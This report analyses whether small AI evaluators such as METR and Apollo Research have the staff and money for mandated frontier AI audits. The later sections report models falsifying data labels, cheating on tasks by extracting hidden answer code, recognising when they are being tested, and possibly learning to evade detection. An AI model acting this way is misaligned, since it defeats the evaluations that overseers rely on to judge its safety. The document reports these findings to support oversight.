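# Capacity limits of small AI evaluation nonprofits for recurring frontier audits

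## Who would be audited, how often, and under what rules

A frontier AI audit is an outside check on how a developer of the most capable AI models handles the dangers those models may pose. The field is young and small, and a few organisations do much of the hands-on work. The main ones are METR, a Californian nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, and Apollo Research, a London group that studies whether models deceive the people who test and use them. So far they have mostly worked at the developers' invitation, but governments now want more regular audits. Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028, and six large companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of 2026. Whether organisations of this size could do that much work depends first on how many companies need an audit, how often they need one, and what the auditor has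 to check.

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. American state laws set numerical thresholds. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a "large" frontier developer as one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A *safety framework* is a developer's published rules for which dangers it tests for and what safeguards it then applies. The dangers these frameworks most often cover are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. METR, one of the most likely auditors of these frameworks, proposed the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one in September of that year.

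A *model evaluation* is a set of tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. It is called a *pre-deployment evaluation* when testers run it before the model's public release. Outsiders can do much of this testing through the same interface that paying customers use. A *compliance audit* is an outside check of whether a developer followed its safety framework. Auditors examine the company rather than a model, including its records, its staff, and what decisions the staff made and when.

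A commitment in OpenAI's framework, quoted in METR's survey of published frameworks, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), shows the difference. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the assistance is judged against the tools available in 2021. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized".

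To check whether OpenAI kept that promise for a particular model, an auditor would need the test results, their dates, and the exact version of the model tested, because a developer can go on training after the tests. The auditor would also need to know how hard the testers tried, since a model that refuses to answer or gets a careless prompt looks weaker than it is. The auditor would then need to know who judged whether the model had crossed the threshold, on what evidence, and whether anyone disagreed. If it had crossed, the auditor would want a description of the safeguards, the results of attempts to break them, and logs showing that they were running on the day of release.

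Most of this is paperwork, and a careful auditor from almost any profession could check the dates and the order of events. But applying the words "meaningful" and "sufficiently" requires someone who understands the biology tests well enough to say whether they measured the right thing, and who may have to run some of them again. The amount of technical judgement an audit includes probably affects its cost, and who can do it, more than any other factor.

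### How many developers

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish a framework, and four more joined later. As of December 2025, METR counted twelve that had done so: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. (xAI's framework now belongs to SpaceX, which took over the company in early 2026.) METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also lists the other eight. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had covered only AI that runs on its devices. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers, appears in the index.

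METR identified common elements in the twelve frameworks, but several companies left some of these elements out, so audits under the frameworks would differ. The table lists METR's counts and the gaps among the six companies that have agreed to hire auditors: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

| Element of the framework | Frameworks with it, of 12 | Companies without it, among the six |
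|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| Some form of internal or outside oversight | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights (the files that make up a trained model) | 11 | None |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Nvidia |
| Timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 | Nvidia, SpaceX (xAI) |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | SpaceX (xAI) |
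| Commitment to draw out a model's full capability in tests | 7 | Nvidia, SpaceX (xAI) |

If a framework has no capability threshold, an auditor cannot check whether the developer has crossed one, so the audit is shorter, cheaper and less informative. A developer can therefore make its audit easier by promising less, and an outside compliance check does not prevent this. These counts are a year old and some of the gaps may have closed since, but developers still have an incentive to promise less.

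Of the twelve companies, the revenue test in the American definitions would probably exempt only the smallest from a compulsory audit, such as Magic and perhaps Cohere. The computing test may well exempt more, though outsiders can often only estimate how much computing went into a model. Microsoft and Amazon have frameworks and vast revenues but are not among the six companies that promised the White House an auditor. A fair low estimate is therefore that six companies would need an audit in a given year, and a reasonable high estimate is twelve, unless the large Chinese developers come into scope.

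### The White House Accord

The nearest deadline, 31 December 2026, is also the loosest. At the end of September 2026, the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to the resulting White House statement, quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post, December 2026), each company will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of that month.

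Also by 31 December, the companies are to form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls, including controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The minimum standards for those controls are not due until 31 January 2027, which is also the date by which each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance with the Accord. The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the standards they might audit against exist. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

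It is also unclear what they are to audit. Monitoring "model safety" could mean testing models, checking the new internal controls, or checking the company against its own safety framework. The published commitments don't specify which, or whether the work repeats each year. A company could satisfy the wording by signing a contract with a large accounting firm on 30 December. The Accord creates six customers at once, but it is unclear how much work they will order.

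### What the laws require

Illinois is the only American state that requires frontier developers to hire an auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 110 to none in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. From then on, the company must retain an independent third-party auditor every year.

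Lawyers differ slightly on the scope of the audit. *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (DLA Piper, 2026) quotes the statute as requiring an audit of compliance with the section on frontier AI frameworks. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of compliance with all of the act's obligations, which would be more work. Either way, the audit centres on the framework, because the act obliges a developer to comply with the framework it publishes. The auditor has to report whether the developer substantially complied, explain each deviation, recommend improvements, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority. That authority is hard to judge from documents alone, so the auditor would probably need to conduct interviews.

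The act also restricts who may conduct audits. According to Levi and colleagues, the auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. Few organisations can meet both requirements. METR and Apollo have the technical expertise, while accountants know the auditing standards.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send a redacted copy to the state's attorney general and its emergency management agency, and publish the redacted report with a summary. The developer chooses the redactions, within limits, and DLA Piper finds no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to see the full text. A company that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For the smallest company the law covers, with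 revenue just above $500 million, the maximum penalties are about 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue. If a thorough audit costs more than $1 million, a first penalty would cost the company less than the audit, though the bad publicity would presumably outweigh the savings.

**California** acted first but did not require audits. SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, relies on documents that large frontier developers write themselves. Each developer must publish a framework, comply with it, and review it at least once a year, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess both catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. With each new or substantially modified frontier model, the developer must also publish a report that includes "the extent to which third-party evaluators were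 involved". A developer that involved none can comply by saying so. Developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, set out amendments that would have required an annual third-party audit of each developer's compliance with its own safety protocol. The committee set the start date at 2030 to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The enacted law omits this requirement, but Illinois has in effect revived it, starting in 2028. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* quotes Representative Daniel Didech, who carried the bill in the House, on a "developing robust ecosystem" of small boutique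 firms, alongside large international accounting firms capable of doing the audits. Illinois lawmakers still delayed the start by a year, from 2027. Californian legislators had judged a year earlier that much the same industry needed until 2030, so at most one of these judgements can be right unless the industry grew remarkably in the months between.

California has since begun to regulate the auditors themselves, with two further laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and that AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the register must exist by 1 January 2029, and from that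 date only registered auditors may carry out a "covered" audit, meaning an assessment of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. On these accounts, neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. The laws could reduce the supply of auditors before they increase it, since a small nonprofit will have to register and meet the standards before it can carry out covered audits.

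**New York** has followed California closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two states mandate identical frameworks and transparency reports, so New York too requires developers only to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee the law. As in California, an audit requirement was dropped. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the bill as introduced would have required large developers to retain third-party auditors and report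 annually to the attorney general. Neither state requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

In **the European Union**, the AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents since August 2025. The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is one way for a company to show that it meets these requirements. Meta declined to sign it. Signatories agree to write a framework with measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, and to assess once a year whether they are following it. They may do this assessment themselves.

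The Code's strictest requirement for outside evaluation applies to individual models. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. They are exempt if the model is similar to another already shown to be safe, or if they have searched early and in good faith, for instance through a public call, and found no qualified evaluator to appoint. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment. In Europe, at least, a shortage of evaluators would therefore reduce the number of outside tests without delaying any release.

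More rules may follow. DLA Piper reports that a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license verification organisations for large developers to hire. It also reports that a Virginia law orders a study of the same model. The Illinois act lets developers comply with a designated federal standard instead of the state's, but only if the federal standard requires third-party audits that are at least as rigorous.

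### Yearly audits and frequent releases

Only the Illinois audit has a fixed yearly schedule. The timing of the Californian and New York reports, and of the outside tests under the European Code, depends on model releases, which happen much more often than once a year. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December, an average gap of about two months. If six developers each released a major model every two months, there would be 36 releases a year and six annual compliance audits. With twelve developers, there would be 72 releases and twelve audits. These figures illustrate scale and are not a forecast, because developers vary a good deal and the smaller ones release less often. Still, an organisation that promised a pre-deployment evaluation of every major model would take on several times as many assignments as one that promised a yearly audit of every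 developer, though each would be shorter.

Developers partly determine how many of their releases require a report. SB 53 requires one for a "substantially modified" model, but each developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. Two companies could make the same change to a model, reach different answers, and both comply with the law.

The frameworks also change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework from May 2025, version 3.0 from February 2026, versions 3.1 and 3.2 from April, and version 3.3 from May. By November, the current version was 3.4. An audit of Anthropic for the calendar year 2026 would have to establish which of these six versions was in force on the day of each decision. SB 53 helps somewhat, because a developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification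 within 30 days. The auditor would still have to read all six versions and check whether the company dropped any commitment shortly before having to keep it.

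## METR and Apollo Research: staff, money and hiring

METR and Apollo Research together employ roughly 60 people, but many of them don't test AI models. Some run the offices, some advise governments, and some at Apollo build a commercial product. Probably fewer than 30 could work on evaluating frontier developers in a given year. Both organisations want to grow. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but it has found hiring researchers harder than raising money.

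### METR's staff

In November 2026 METR listed 25 technical staff and seven operations staff on its website. Those 32 don't include its leadership and policy staff, among them Beth Barnes, the former OpenAI researcher who founded and runs METR, and Chris Painter, its president. The total is probably around 40.

Business Insider reported that METR had 35 staff after visiting its Berkeley office in July 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese retelling of the magazine's interview with Barnes. If both numbers are right, METR added about five people between July and November. But the two counts may cover different people, so the growth could be smaller or larger.

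The list of 25 may also be missing a few names. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November, has eleven contributors. Eight are on the list and one is Barnes, but the other two, Brian Goodrich and Nikola Jurkovic, are missing from it. METR also works with outside research collaborators, so the two may not be employees.

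Nearly a third of METR's listed technical staff contributed to the same study, though the number of hours each of them spent is not public. The study covered public models, and METR did not write it for a developer or a regulator. METR does a lot of this kind of research, which leaves its researchers less time to check companies' safeguards. Some of the technical staff also specialize in other fields, such as Tom Cunningham, an economist who came from OpenAI.

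METR has to keep up this research even in a busy year, because its tests become less useful as models improve. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need for it. In *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, a 2026 advert for people to run its tests, METR described this measure as close to saturation, meaning that the best models now pass so many of the tasks that the results no longer separate the strongest models from one another. METR expected to be running a replacement over the following 6 to 18 months. It also plans to make evaluations faster, more reliable and more numerous, which would add to the staff's work until the new tests and tools are ready.

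### METR's money

METR's first large grant came in October 2024. The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED, raised about $38 million for a joint project by METR and the research institute RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of that was for METR, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

METR's only full year of accounts is also from 2024. Its tax filing, in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, gives revenue of $13.6 million and a budget of $8.2 million for the fiscal year that ended in December 2024. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, an entry in a directory for grant-makers, wrongly dates the same figures to 2025. ProPublica had no filing for 2025 as of August 2026, so METR's spending in that year is not yet public.

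METR took in $13,639,155 in 2024, almost all of it in donations, and spent $8,234,524. The revenue probably overstates how much new money it raised. METR began as a project of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and some of the 2024 income may have been METR's own earlier funds, transferred from this former parent. Impala lists the Alignment Research Center as one of three bodies that gave METR grants that year, and METR's net assets at the end of 2024 exactly equal its surplus for the year, so it started the year with none.

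The spending figure is probably a little low for a similar reason. Six of the eleven people whose pay the filing lists also received a combined $458,000 or so from a related organisation. This was presumably the Alignment Research Center, paying them for the part of the year before they moved.

About half of the $8.2 million went on salaries. No one listed in the filing received more than about $275,000, including benefits and money from the related organisation. METR now advertises jobs at up to $503,000, so its spending per person has almost certainly risen a good deal since then.

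By late 2025 METR had three workstreams: assessing risk at AI companies, measuring what models can do, and studying how well automated monitors catch models that misbehave. METR told donors in its *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November, that each workstream could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. The total of about $15 million is nearly twice what METR spent in 2024.

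Donors then committed far more. An entry of 14 August 2026 in METR's *Updates* puts the commitments of the previous six months at around $71 million. The money is for studying what models can do on their own, tracking whether AI is speeding up its own development, evaluating monitoring systems, assessing risk at companies and investigating incidents, among other projects. The entry doesn't give the number of years over which donors will pay. METR would receive more than four times its 2024 budget each year if they pay over two years, but about $14 million a year, slightly less than it had asked for in November, if they pay over five.

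Suppose the average salary is $400,000, near the middle of METR's current range for technical staff, and salaries are still half of all spending. Each employee then costs roughly $800,000 a year, and 40 employees cost $32 million. At that rate, the new commitments would pay for the present team for a little over two years, or for a team twice the size for just over one. The money should last somewhat longer, since operations staff presumably earn less than researchers. METR can therefore expand, but it would need further donations to keep a much larger organisation running for long.

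METR lists many donors, including foundations such as Pew, Packard and Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, and it takes no money from AI companies.

### Apollo Research

Apollo started in 2023 with eight people and a startup grant of about $1.5 million. It is harder to track than METR, partly because it operated until 2026 under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives and manages money for a smaller project. Sponsored projects generally don't file their own accounts, so Apollo has no equivalent of METR's tax filing. Apollo is now a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose.

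Apollo Research gave the clearest count of its evaluators in an October 2025 job advert, *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*. It named eleven members of the evaluations team, whom the chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, managed and advised. That team alone was larger than Apollo's whole staff two years earlier. By January 2026 Apollo also listed three technical staff who had not been on the team in October. Between October 2025 and September 2026, Apollo named 22 people in the advert and on its website: 14 technical staff, three governance staff, two operations staff and the three leaders. Some of them may have left, and there are probably others, so 20 to 30 is a fair estimate of the total staff.

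Apollo moved away from evaluation during 2026. It is known for testing for *scheming*, an AI model's covert pursuit of goals that its developers don't want, and in 2025 it ran evaluations for all the major developers. In May, Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced that the company was shifting its research to whether future models will have such goals by default and whether training can remove them, which it calls the science of scheming. Apollo wrote that evaluations "are now our second priority" because tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do.

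This is a reasonable choice for a research group, but it's awkward for anyone who hopes Apollo will supply audits. An auditor has to check the models a company has now, on the company's timetable, even if the auditor learns nothing new from them. Apollo still tests models. The same update describes evaluation campaigns as central to its research, and Apollo was still recruiting people to design and run them with developers. But it will presumably choose the campaigns that best serve its research, which may not be the ones a regulator would want.

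The rest of Apollo's growth is in monitoring and policy. A monitoring team, half research and half product, builds Watcher, a tool companies can use to supervise AI coding agents, which write and run software on their own. Watcher blocks dangerous actions as they happen and keeps records for later analysis. The governance team advises on loss of control, AI companies' use of their own models, and the automation of AI research. It planned to open a Washington office in June 2026. Apollo had three people in a new San Francisco office in May and aimed to have more than ten there by the end of the year.

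Apollo has not published headcounts by team, but the job labels on its website partly show how its staff are divided. By September 2026, Apollo Research's *About Apollo* listed Hobbhahn, who had been managing the evaluators a year earlier, under "Monitoring & Product". Of the evaluators named in the October advert, Alexander Meinke and Jérémy Scheurer were in "Science" and Rusheb Shah was in "Infrastructure & Security". Charlotte Stix, Matteo Pistillo and Alejandro Ortega worked on governance.

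The monitoring staff can still contribute to outside testing, because people who build monitors are well placed to attack other people's. Apollo Research reported in a recruitment post that it had successfully tested the defences of Anthropic's "auto-mode" and planned more such campaigns with several developers. However, the jobs advertised in that post included an engineering manager, a full-stack engineer and a product security engineer for Watcher. People in those jobs will spend most of the year on customers' needs. Apollo wrote that the "main blocker" for its monitoring work was "having more hands on deck."

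### Why hiring lags behind money

Barnes likewise said in the Business Insider interview, as 金融界 retells it, that METR would ideally be many times larger and had been able to raise the money it needed, but was held back by the supply of talent. According to the article, METR's top advertised salary of $503,000 had not solved the shortage. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, told the magazine that the lack of people already limited how many questions the team could study, and that a field with ten times the talent would be very welcome.

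In an earlier forum post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Barnes also called hiring the central constraint, but added that fundraising limited it to some degree, "especially given the skyrocketing comp that AI companies are offering". At the time, METR was still open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, which it now refuses. The $71 million seems to have eased the fundraising problem since then, though AI companies' pay still matters.

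METR has raised its pay substantially. In 2024 it offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000. By June 2026 it was advertising technical jobs at $286,000 to $503,000, about 80% higher at the bottom of the range and almost 40% higher at the top. METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top AI labs.

Base salary is only part of what those labs pay, however. Hale (2026) reported in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* that Anthropic's staff cost it more than $100,000 per person per month. That is over $1.2 million a year, more than twice the highest salary METR advertises. The comparison is a little unfair to METR because that cost probably includes shares and taxes as well as salary, but the shares are the important difference. Painter told Business Insider that METR's pay is similar to the companies' except that it can't offer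 equity.

The claim that METR lacks people rather than money is true only at its current salaries. If it paid each of its 25 technical staff $1.2 million a year, their salaries would total $30 million, and the new commitments would last less than two and a half years even with no new hires. Donors might reasonably refuse to fund that. Higher pay would also do little at first to increase the number of qualified people. It would mostly move them between employers, which helps if they come from a developer's product team but not if they come from another evaluator.

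METR wants skills that frontier developers also want. Its 2024 advert listed several as a bonus, including cybersecurity, running large models efficiently, building complicated systems for many AI agents at once, and experience at a frontier developer. The 2026 advert, for a post focused on carrying out research, put more weight on software engineering than on research science. Evaluators need good engineers to tell whether a model failed a test only because the set-up was badly built. Developers will pay for engineers who can do this because they can also improve the model.

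Company-wide audits need an even wider range of people. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He argues that an audit team has to match the development team role for role, and can't audit any role it lacks. Taken literally, this standard would rule out METR and Apollo as sole auditors of any large developer. It's probably too strict for the paperwork in a compliance audit. It's more convincing for the technical judgements, because some of them concern biology and neither organisation specialises in that.

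The legal and organisational side is short of people too. In *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas whose courses teach some of the necessary skills, says that very few people are asking, and able to answer, the technical questions and the related questions about how companies govern themselves. Irwin concludes that there aren't enough qualified people for a strong system of outside audits, and that training them may take longer than many expect. Irwin's example is a Massachusetts bill, pending in November 2026, that would require a compliance audit every year and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk roughly every four months, which is much more than the Illinois law requires.

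Painter was more optimistic. He suggested to Business Insider that more employees of AI companies might join METR once clear regulation existed, and that the field could then grow very quickly. This is plausible, because an engineer may hesitate to give up shares for a job whose influence depends on companies' goodwill. A legal duty to hire auditors would make the job more secure and perhaps more attractive. But the idea is untested, and Illinois developers don't have to hire an auditor until 2028. An organisation that waits until then to recruit will have inexperienced staff when the first audits fall due.

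Recruiting from developers also creates conflicts of interest. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left for METR. It also reported that one of the lead outside investigators of a security incident at OpenAI is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the companies. Companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and former insiders are well suited to the work.

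Both sides have a point, and the conflict also affects staffing. If a former Anthropic employee has to stay out of Anthropic's audit, METR has one person fewer for it. This would hardly matter at an accounting firm with thousands of staff, but METR has 25 technical staff, and excluding a few from each developer's audit could leave out the only person who understands a particular system.

The safest way to add evaluators is to train new ones, and METR has begun to do so. Between March and June 2026, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR hired researchers from top PhD programmes, gave full-time jobs to some of its best infrastructure contractors, and took on new operations and policy staff, including an experienced chief operating officer. The researchers from PhD programmes add to the number of evaluators in the field, but they will need time before they can lead an assessment of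 a large company. The contractors were already working for METR, so making them permanent adds less capacity than hiring new people would.

### Staff available for evaluation

The number of these people who could evaluate frontier developers in a given year depends on how much research METR and Apollo are willing to put off. If METR's 25 technical staff are split across its three workstreams as evenly as the money it sought for 2026, roughly eight assess risk at companies. Including those who measure what models can do brings the total to about 17. Apollo's eleven evaluators in October 2025 are close to an upper limit, because evaluation has since stopped being its top priority and at least one of the eleven has moved to other work. A plausible range for Apollo is five to ten, excluding the monitoring team.

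The table also gives the totals in person-months (one person working full time for one month). These figures do not allow for holidays, training, or the time it takes to build new tests.

| Group | People | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| METR, all staff | About 40 (estimated) | 32 technical and operations staff named in November 2026, plus leadership and policy |
| METR, technical staff | 25 | Named on its website in November 2026 |
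| METR, available for evaluation | 8 to 17 (estimated) | One or two of three equal workstreams |
| Apollo, all staff | 20 to 30 (estimated) | 22 people named between October 2025 and September 2026 |
| Apollo, evaluations team | 11 | Named in a job advert in October 2025 |
| Apollo, available for evaluation | 5 to 10 (estimated) | The team of 2025, less those who have moved to other work |
| Both, available for evaluation | 13 to 27 (estimated) | About 160 to 320 person-months a year |

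## Short assignments: testing one model and investigating one incident

METR or Apollo usually has a few days or weeks to test a single model before deployment, and an incident investigation can be almost as brief. Neither takes many people, but evaluators spend much longer building and replacing their tests. Computing can also be expensive. For example, a team of three used about $400,000 of it over six days in July and August 2026.

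### Testing a model before its release

OpenAI gave Apollo Research three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, according to Apollo's *A Science of Scheming*, which lists the tests Apollo has run for developers since 2024. Apollo ran the model in six test environments, artificial situations that give a model a chance to deceive people or sabotage work. On two of those days, Apollo could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers.

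In results dated 3 September 2026, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, against 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released about two months earlier. But 41% to 51% of Astra's samples also included a statement that it might be in a test, and a model that behaves well when it recognises a test may behave differently in real use. Because of this awareness and the short time allowed, Apollo concluded that the low rates weren't substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend).

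More time would probably have solved only part of this problem. Apollo could have compared runs in which Astra mentioned a test with runs in which it didn't, or built less obvious situations. It still couldn't have ruled out that the model recognised some tests without mentioning them. Apollo had gone further in February 2026, when it declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. An outside test can therefore use up an evaluator's time without producing a verdict.

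In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI had provided the final GPT-5.6 Sol model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), the raw chain of thought, a set-up guide, and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR did not report how long the test lasted or how many people worked on it.

METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

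| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these numbers a robust measurement. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It also warned that if future models misbehave less, they may only have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation can't determine whether this has happened, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. Because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information, METR told readers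 not to treat the exercise as "robust formal oversight".

METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, with ten business days of API access. It used five tasks and received no payment. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It did not assess the model's alignment or try to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

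Anthropic nevertheless used outside testing to support a judgement under its own framework. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published on the same day as METR's summary, reports that the model is far from able to replace the company's researchers, and that AI has not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". That may well be true, but a hurried reader could mistake METR's work for a compliance audit. A compliance auditor would have to see the internal measurements behind the claim about pace and judge whether they were sound.

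### What fills the days

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why even a standard test takes a while. METR first sets up access to the model. If the model is unreleased, this means adding access controls and fixing problems with an unfamiliar interface. METR then tries the model on a small set of practice tasks and adjusts the software that lets it use tools, so that the model doesn't fail for trivial reasons. After that, METR starts the main test, which repeats each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all.

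Those runs should take about a day, but the infrastructure breaks or a task turns out to be faulty, and METR has to restart some of them. Software and staff then look for cheating, several people review the suspicious runs, and METR calculates the result. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks. Apollo's three days with Astra would not have been enough, and the ten business days METR had with Opus 5.5 would have left little or no spare time.

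METR doesn't publish staff numbers for these jobs. If two people worked full time through the ten business days and spent another five preparing and writing up, the job would take about one and a half person-months. A team of three that spent two weeks on preparation and writing, in addition to Apollo's three days of testing, would need nearly two. One to two person-months is therefore a reasonable guess for a short testing assignment, provided the tests are ready.

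Even so, METR can't cover every release. By mid-2026 it had no published time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it warned that limited capacity could lead it to skip some releases entirely. Apollo's list has eight entries for the first ten months of 2026. Five are for OpenAI models, and Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic have one each, with Anthropic's being the only entry without an assessment.

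The work also arrives unevenly. METR (2026) again had ten business days to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1, and published the evaluation on 1 September. It published its evaluation of Opus 5.5 on 22 September. METR (2026) dated its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, though they didn't appear until Anthropic released the model in November. METR thus finished three evaluations for one developer in little more than three weeks. If OpenAI and Google had each wanted the same in September, METR would have needed several teams at once, even if it had little work in October.

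### Replacing worn-out tests

An evaluator can finish in ten days only if it already has tests that are hard enough, and tests don't stay hard for long. In October 2026, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon nearly saturated Apollo's suite of sabotage tests, which measure whether a model can sabotage AI research. It also outscored the human experts Apollo used for comparison. These results made Apollo less confident that it knew the limits of the model's abilities. A near-perfect score doesn't show how far a model's abilities exceed what the test requires.

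In February, GPT-5.3-Codex had already scored near-perfectly on Apollo's tests of sabotage in AI research. Unless Apollo made the tests harder after that, it kept using tests close to their ceiling for eight months while developers released several stronger models.

METR has the same difficulty with its software tasks and considers any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but couldn't find one. METR wrote that it would have to develop more hard, ready-to-use tasks to find a limit by testing alone. It concluded that Mythos 5 was roughly in line with the existing trend, partly because a small amount of information from Anthropic suggested this.

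By the time of the Mythos 5.1 evaluation, METR's main evidence was information from the company. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a staff member, and METR supplemented these with its own tests. This saves the evaluator a great deal of work, and METR could have run far fewer benchmarks itself in ten days. But it makes the evaluation less independent, because METR has to trust that Anthropic ran the benchmarks properly and chose a fair selection of them.

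Harder tests are expensive partly because people have to take them too. METR sets the length of most tasks by paying professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt them. Most of the tasks behind its original calculation took these contractors eight hours or less, according to its February progress report (METR, 2026). If METR wanted 50 new tasks of 40 hours each, with three human attempts at each, the attempts alone would take 6,000 hours, or about 37 person-months. Contractors could do most of that work, but METR's staff would still have to design the tasks, hire qualified people, and check the results.

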